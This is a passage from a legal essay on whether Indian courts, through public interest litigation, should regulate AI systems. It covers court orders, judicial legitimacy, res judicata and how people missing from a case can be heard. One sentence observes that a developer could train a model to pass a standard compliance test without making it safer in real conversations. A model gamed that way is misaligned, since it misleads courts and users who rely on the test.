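A direct restriction has the most polycentric effects and is the hardest to enforce. One forbidden answer might be a rare failure rather than disobedience, so the court would have to say how often the model may fail and who will test it. If the developer is abroad and ignores the order, the court may do better to issue orders to the Indian businesses that use the model. For example, it could order an online pharmacy to stop its assistant from advising children about doses. That would protect the pharmacy's customers without affecting the nurses' use of the model.

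### Orders about technology that keeps changing

One of Fuller's objections to courts setting prices was that they move too slowly for a changing economy. AI changes faster than most of what courts supervise. Delhi's bus operators took almost four and a half years to carry out the Supreme Court's order to switch to natural gas. If a court had issued an order on chatbots when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and companies had taken equally long to comply, they would finish in about April 2027. By then, an order written for the original version would be useless.

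Some standing orders can still last. Godavarman's case has produced rules that still apply after 30 years, partly because the dictionary meaning of "forest" does not depend on a particular technology. A duty to tell people that software helped decide their claim, and to let them appeal to a human, could last just as long. An order is more likely to become outdated if it names a model version or prescribes a technical method, such as a certain kind of filter.

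Judges could avoid this by ordering a result, for example that a chatbot must not encourage children to harm themselves. Such an order would also apply to the developer's next model, but it would be vaguer, and courts are reluctant to punish someone for contempt unless the breach is clear. A standard test would make a breach clearer, but a developer could train its model to pass the test without making it safer in real conversations, so somebody would have to keep changing the test.

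A review date would force the court to reconsider an order before it became useless or harmful. For AI, the review might come after a year or when the developer replaces the model, whichever is sooner. The default if nobody acts by then matters as much as the date itself. If the order expires, the developer has a reason to delay, but if it continues, companies may have to obey a rule that no longer makes sense. A court could let technical requirements expire unless someone shows they are still needed, and keep a basic protection for users in place until the developer shows that something else works as well.

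Reviews take time too, and a court with almost 96,000 pending cases may not hold them on schedule. It could delegate the routine ones. By September 2025, a monitoring committee in the Delhi land-use case had dealt with 1,399 of the 1,443 complaints it had received. A second committee, of two retired High Court judges, had heard about 1,300 of some 1,380 challenges to the first committee's decisions and reports. Committees can therefore handle many disputes, though these figures don't measure how well they decided them.

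A committee on AI could similarly update the tests, grant exceptions and hear complaints about its order, leaving the judges to decide only whether it had exceeded its powers. It would need money, the power to demand records and members who understand current models, but many people with that knowledge work for AI companies. Having too many committees can also cause confusion. In a November 2025 judgment about the Delhi Ridge, a forested area of the capital, India's Supreme Court gave a single board responsibility and abolished the other committees that courts and governments had appointed.

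If a suitable regulator already exists, the court could order it to write the technical rules and revise them every year, instead of creating a committee. If none exists, the court could appoint a committee for a fixed period and end its role when a statutory body takes over. But judges cannot make Parliament create that body, so a temporary committee could still last for decades.

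## Whether unelected judges and self-appointed petitioners should decide

Even with good evidence and a workable order, a court may be the wrong body to decide. Most people affected by an order about AI will not have voted for the judge, chosen the petitioner or heard of the case.

### The case for leaving AI policy to elected bodies

Much of AI policy involves trading benefits for some people against risks to others, as in the earlier example of a model that discusses medicine doses. Legal training does not prepare judges to weigh one against the other. Legislators can bargain over a rule and fund compensation for the people who lose by it, and voters can remove legislators who get it wrong.

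The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (2006) developed the best-known version of this argument in *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*. He imagined a society with a working elected legislature, independent courts and a general commitment to rights, whose members sincerely disagree about what those rights require. Some citizens will lose whoever decides, and they may ask why the people who decided had the power to do so. If the legislature decided, the answer is that every voter had an equal say in choosing its members. Judges also decide by majority vote, but they count only their own votes.

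Waldron also doubted that judges reason better about rights than legislators. He compared the British Parliament's debates on abortion in the 1960s with *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 American ruling. The legislators argued at length about the moral question, while the judges gave it a few paragraphs in a long opinion. But his main objection was that judicial review is an unfair process. Hutchinson (2008), in *A 'Hard Core' Case Against Judicial Review*, summarises Waldron as finding the arguments about results inconclusive and those about process overwhelming.

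The objection is stronger in India, where senior judges largely choose new Supreme Court judges, and panels of two or three decide most of the court's cases.

However, Waldron was writing about courts that override legislation and did not object to courts that make officials obey it. His argument therefore allows a judge to order a ministry to enforce an existing statute, but it counts heavily against a request such as Aarati Sah's for a licensing system, because judges would have to write a general law themselves.

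### When politics fails to respond

The American legal scholar John Hart Ely accepted that elected bodies should make most policy, but he thought courts had to keep elections and legislatures open. In *Democracy and Distrust* (1980), he compared a judge to a referee, who steps in when one team has an unfair advantage, not because the wrong team has scored. Ely wanted courts to act when people in power stop others from replacing them, or when a majority persistently disregards a minority's interests.

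Diffuse harm does not fit the second category well, because the people harmed may be the majority. Another American scholar, Bruce Ackerman, argued in 1985 that Ely's approach overlooked a weakness of large, scattered groups. People who each lose a little, or do not know who else has lost, usually don't organise, whereas a small group whose members know each other can. A few AI companies can pay for lobbyists more easily than 50 million chatbot users can.

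The Australian legal scholar Rosalind Dixon answers Waldron more directly in *The Core Case*. She defends "weak-form" review, in which the legislature can override the court by ordinary means, and would keep stronger review for democracies in serious trouble. In *Responsive Judicial Review* (2023), she identifies three failures that courts may be able to correct. A party or leader may be entrenching its own power. Legislators may have a blind spot and not foresee how a law would affect some people. Or inertia may keep a change that has support from reaching the top of the agenda.

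Inertia is the most useful of these ideas for AI, but also the easiest to abuse, because almost anyone who loses a political argument can claim to have been ignored. Dixon herself warns that court rulings can also create inertia, because legislators may leave a judge's rule in place instead of thinking about the subject.

In *The Core of an Uneasy Case for Judicial Review* (2008), Richard Fallon offers a different reply to Waldron. He concedes for the sake of argument that courts are no better than legislatures at defining rights. He would still let either one veto a law that might violate a fundamental right, because he thinks that failing to protect a right is usually worse than protecting it too much. That is a good reason to let a court stop the police from using facial recognition, but a weaker reason to let it order the government to restrict chatbots, since the restriction might itself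 violate users' right to receive information.

### Whether Indian politics is blocked or still deciding

Indian policymaking on AI-generated content does not look blocked. The government's labelling rules are already in force, and in October 2025 the Election Commission told parties to label AI-generated campaign material. Petitioners may think these rules are too weak, but that is a disagreement about policy.

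The government has also decided to wait on a general AI law. In guidelines published in November 2025, the technology ministry relied mostly on existing laws and saw no immediate need for a separate statute. A court that ordered comprehensive regulation would be overruling that choice. But a ministry made the choice, not Parliament. Waldron's argument depends on the equal votes behind a legislature, so judges have less reason to defer to an official's guidelines than to an Act.

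Data protection shows how slowly a government can act even after accepting that it should. The Supreme Court recognised privacy as a fundamental right in 2017, Parliament passed a data protection law in 2023, and the government did not issue the detailed rules until November 2025. Some of the delay came from real disagreement about the bill, but a judge who looked only at the delay could easily have mistaken it for a refusal to act.

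The case for judicial intervention is strongest for the government's own AI systems. Voters cannot object to software they do not know about, and the officials who would have to disclose it may be embarrassed by its errors. Granting Narendra Kumar Goswami's request for a list of high-risk systems would have informed voters and legislators and left the policy to them. Ely's argument supports that request much better than it supports a court-written code on AI ethics.

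Deepfakes in elections could become another such case, because the politicians who write the rules may benefit from the fakes. A court would need evidence that they do, such as a ruling party repeatedly breaking labelling rules while officials punish only its opponents.

In less clear cases, the judges could ask the government what it is deciding and when it expects to finish. If the government gives a date and explains any delay, it is probably still deciding. If it keeps promising a policy and misses several dates without explanation, the petitioner's claim of inertia becomes more convincing.

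### A petitioner whom nobody chose

Voters can remove a legislator, and members can leave a consumer organisation, but the public has no such control over a bad PIL petitioner. The petitioner chooses the defendant, the evidence and the remedy to seek on behalf of people who may disagree with all of these choices.

The Indian lawyer Mathews Nedumpara (2024) argues in *No PIL can be filed as a private case* that only the Attorney General and the states' Advocates General, who answer to elected governments, should speak for the public in court. He rejects petitions on behalf of the public at large, and calls the activists who bring them self-appointed and often privately funded. He accepts what he calls "pro bono litigation", in which a volunteer helps a prisoner or labourer enforce that person's own rights.

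His proposal would give the decision to the government that petitioners usually want to sue. India's Attorney General advises the central government and serves at its pleasure, so would be very unlikely to petition against a ministry's secret use of AI. Elected American state attorneys general are more independent and can sue federal agencies, which they are not part of.

In *Why I Oppose PIL*, Nedumpara (2026) also concedes that he has gained from a petition himself, and thanks his neighbour for a case that dealt with the stench of rotting fish waste near their homes. He argues that it was not really a PIL, because residents may ask a court to make the authorities do their duty. This distinction works for a local smell, but it would rule out challenges to most diffuse AI harms, because they are not confined to one neighbourhood.

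A better reply is that a petitioner only asks the question and does not decide it. In *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, Cohen and Suzor (2024) argue that people outside AI companies need ways to challenge decisions made in the public's name, because consultations tend to leave someone out. They write mainly about how companies govern AI, but the point applies to governments too. On this view, a petitioner needs no mandate to raise an objection, just as a journalist needs none to report a scandal. But a badly argued case, unlike a bad news story, can prevent others from raising the same objection later.

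### What happens when a petitioner loses

*Res judicata* is the rule against relitigating a matter that a court has finally decided. In ordinary Indian lawsuits it applies to the same parties and people who claim through them, and covers points they raised or should have raised. Section 11 of the Code of Civil Procedure, which Legal Service India reproduces, extends the rule to everyone who shares a public right that somebody has litigated in good faith.

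The Supreme Court of India (2021) explained how this works in PIL when it considered the government's plan to sell its remaining shares in Hindustan Zinc, a mining company. It quoted a 2006 ruling about an infrastructure project in the state of Karnataka. A retired chief engineer had unsuccessfully argued that the project took too much land. Because he had acted in good faith and knew the subject, the result "binds the public at large", and nobody else could bring a PIL on the same or a connected issue.

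Courts have created some exceptions:

- A dismissal without reasons does not block a later petition, because nobody can tell what the judges decided. In 2012 the Court had turned away a workers' union's challenge to the Hindustan Zinc sale in one sentence, so the 2021 petitioners could still bring theirs.
- The first case must have been brought in good faith. In a dispute over a Bombay bus depot, reported on Indian Kanoon, the High Court found that a disgruntled builder had put up the first petitioner. The Supreme Court reversed the High Court in 1985 on other grounds, but it agreed that such a case would not bind the public.
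- Judges may relax the rule when the matter is grave. The Court did this in the 1980s in a case about limestone mining, partly because its earlier order had not considered the forest conservation law.

Under these exceptions, most of the failed AI petitions of 2025 and 2026 would not block later ones, since the judges did not rule on the merits. The exceptions would not help if an honest petitioner prepared poorly and lost after a full hearing. Suppose an organisation relies on screenshots to argue that companion chatbots harm teenagers, and the court hears both sides and finds no harm. Two years later, a second organisation brings a case with hospital data. The developer could argue that the first organisation should have found the data. The second could reply that the evidence is new and the model has changed, but it would have to win that argument before its case could go ahead.

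In Brazil, a judgment in a collective case over a diffuse interest normally binds everyone, but if the court dismissed the case for lack of evidence, any authorised body may sue again with new evidence. Indian judges could achieve much the same by stating in the order that the petition failed for lack of evidence and that others may file again with more.

Judges may not be receptive to petitioners. *SC warns frivolous PILs will be 'nipped in the bud'* (Mohanty, 2026) reports that in late November 2026 the Supreme Court warned that people who try to reopen settled controversies may have to pay costs. That is sensible when nothing has changed, but an AI controversy that a court settled two years ago may have concerned a product that no longer exists.

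The Court can also protect people from an unwanted representative by treating a right as personal. Roy, in *Supreme Court dismisses PIL seeking corrections to municipal electoral rolls*, reports a November 2026 ruling that correcting an entry on the electoral roll is a matter for the individual voter and not ordinarily for a PIL. This stops a stranger from interfering with someone's registration. But if faulty software had deleted 10,000 names, correcting each entry separately would not fix the software.

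### People bound by an order they had no part in

Nedumpara's most serious complaint is that public interest litigation (PIL) can take away the homes or businesses of people who never had a hearing, which is worse than losing the chance to sue. He describes a petition to demolish nine buildings in Mumbra, near Mumbai, that housed more than 4,000 people, none of whom was a party to the case. He thinks a judgment should bind only the people who took part in the case.

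The Supreme Court of India's *Gopi Aqua Farms and Ors. Etc. v. Union of India* (1997) rejected that view. In an earlier public interest litigation, the Court had restricted shrimp farming along the coast to protect the environment. Some farmers then filed petitions arguing that the decision did not bind them because they had not been parties. The judges replied that litigation would never end if a few people could demand a new hearing whenever they had missed the first.

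The farmers had a weaker complaint than the residents of Mumbra. During the first case, the Court had adjourned and told coastal governments to send a notice to every shrimp farm and to advertise the hearing in local newspapers on two consecutive days. Many farmers and their organisations had come and argued. The new petitioners wanted to argue that a shrimp farm was not an "industry" under the relevant rules, a point nobody had raised before despite the publicity. The government's own lawyer now agreed with them and said the first decision rested on a mistake. The judges left the point to be decided in review petitions already pending.

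On 30 November 2026 the Supreme Court dismissed a petition challenging the principle that its judgments and orders bind the public at large, including orders made under its power to do "complete justice" (Shrivastava, 2026, *Supreme Court Dismisses Plea To Declare That PIL Judgments Can't Be Binding*). The dismissal leaves the 1997 and 2006 rulings in place.

Some rule that binds non-parties is necessary. If judgments in public interest litigation (PIL) bound only the parties, any Delhi bus operator who had stayed out of the air pollution case could have kept running diesel buses and demanded a new trial. Legislation also binds people who took no part in making it, although they could at least vote for the legislators.

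But the rule binds more people than its rationale justifies. A petitioner is supposed to represent the public, which is a fair reason to bind people who want the same thing as the petitioner, but not people who want the opposite. The U.S. Supreme Court made this distinction in *Hansberry v. Lee* (1940). White homeowners in Chicago had won a case upholding an agreement that barred Black residents from their neighbourhood, and they tried to enforce the result against a Black family who had bought a house there. The Court held that people who wanted to enforce the agreement could not have represented those who wanted to resist it. Indian courts could likewise bind a developer's critics to the result of a PIL about its chatbot, while letting users who would lose the service be heard if nobody had represented them.

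Ordinary representative suits in India face stricter rules than public interest litigation (PIL). Agrawal (2026), in *Suit Not Liable To Dismissal For Want Of Permission To Sue*, reports an October 2026 Allahabad High Court ruling that people who sue for a group without first getting the court's permission may continue their case, but the result binds only the parties. A PIL can bind the whole country without that permission, because the Supreme Court held in the shrimp case that the procedure for representative suits does not apply to PILs.

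### A public that wants opposite orders

Cohen and Suzor point out that nearly every AI company and government claims to serve "the public interest", and that agreement on the phrase hides disagreement about what it requires. For a general-purpose model, it is also unclear who the public is, because each new use affects new groups. Yet petitioners and judges often refer to the public interest as though there were only one.

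Indian judges have had to decide who the public is in order to run public interest litigation (PIL). Sen (2015), in *The 'Public Interest' in India*, argues that the Supreme Court, by deciding who may speak for the public and by what procedure, created a category different from the citizens who vote. When that category meant prisoners or bonded labourers, its members mostly wanted the same thing. People affected by an AI model may want different things, as these invented examples illustrate.

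| Possible order | Who might ask for it | Who might oppose it |
|---|---|---|
| Developers must get permission before training a model on anyone's work | Writers and photographers | Patients, if the model learns less from medical textbooks |
| Hospitals may not replace interpreters with AI | Interpreters | Patients who arrive at night, when no interpreter is on duty |
| Chatbot companies must keep all conversations for five years | Injured users who need evidence | Users who have confided in a chatbot |
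| Platforms must remove a suspected deepfake within an hour | People whose faces appear in fakes | Journalists whose genuine recordings look suspicious |

Everyone in the table has a respectable interest, and some people belong to both sides, such as a novelist who is also a patient. A court that hears only the writers may not notice that it is choosing between them and the patients. Deciding by majority would not solve the problem because, as Cohen and Suzor note, a majority may fail to recognise a threat that falls mainly on a marginalised group.

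### Ways to include the people who are missing

A court can reduce these problems by finding out who would lose from an order before making it. The shrimp case is a good model for notice. For a chatbot, the judges could require the company to show its users the notice as a short message, which would reach far more of them than a newspaper would. The message would miss people who do not use the product, such as interpreters who may lose work to it, so the court would also have to contact unions and professional bodies.

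Notice is of little use if people cannot then take part. In a 2025 case, the Punjab and Haryana High Court ordered the removal of illegal construction in a district of Gurugram, a city near Delhi, without hearing all the owners. LiveLaw's *Supreme Court Monthly Round-Up* (2025) records that the Supreme Court set the order aside, sent the case back and gave the owners two weeks to ask to join it. Two weeks might be enough for a homeowner who can call a lawyer, but a volunteer group of disabled chatbot users would need longer.

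But a court cannot let everyone in. On 19 November 2026 the Supreme Court ruled on a similar problem in suits about religious and charitable trusts. Anjum (2026) reports in *Section 92 CPC Suit Doesn't Give Every Devotee An Automatic Right* that devotees do not have an automatic right to join a suit merely because it represents them. In an AI case, judges could admit one representative for each distinct position and ask the rest to send written comments. Even a small group should get a place if it has something different to say.

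If nobody comes forward for a group that would clearly lose, the court can appoint an amicus curiae to argue the group's side. Nobody in the group would have chosen this lawyer either, so the amicus should have to consult some of its members and tell the court where they disagree. The same amicus should not represent both the writers and the patients.

Some people will still be left out of a case, and they need a way to be heard afterwards. In an ordinary representative suit whose judgment appears on Vakilsearch, a court reasoned that someone bound by a decree without being named in the suit should be able to ask the court to set it aside if it was obtained by fraud in the other side's absence. A PIL court could go further and, for six months after an order, say, hear anyone who shows that the order harms them in a way nobody had raised. That person could ask for an exception or a change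 without reopening the whole case.

Meeting the democratic objection requires a different safeguard, which is to let the legislature replace the court's order. South Africa's Constitutional Court did this in 2005, when it held that the marriage law unlawfully excluded same-sex couples. It gave Parliament a year to correct the law and said what would happen if Parliament did nothing. Parliament passed its own law in time. The *Vishaka* guidelines from India's Supreme Court were also provisional, but that court set no deadline, and India's Parliament took 16 years to replace them.

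In India, the legal basis for an order also affects whether Parliament can replace it. If judges rely on a statute to require chatbot companies to handle complaints, Parliament can amend the statute. But if they hold that the Constitution demands that exact procedure, a later court may strike down anything weaker. Even a constitutional amendment may not be enough. In 2015 the Supreme Court struck down one that would have given politicians a role in appointing judges, because it damaged what the Court calls the Constitution's basic structure. Judges who want an AI order to be provisional should say that it is one acceptable way to protect a right, and that Parliament may choose another.
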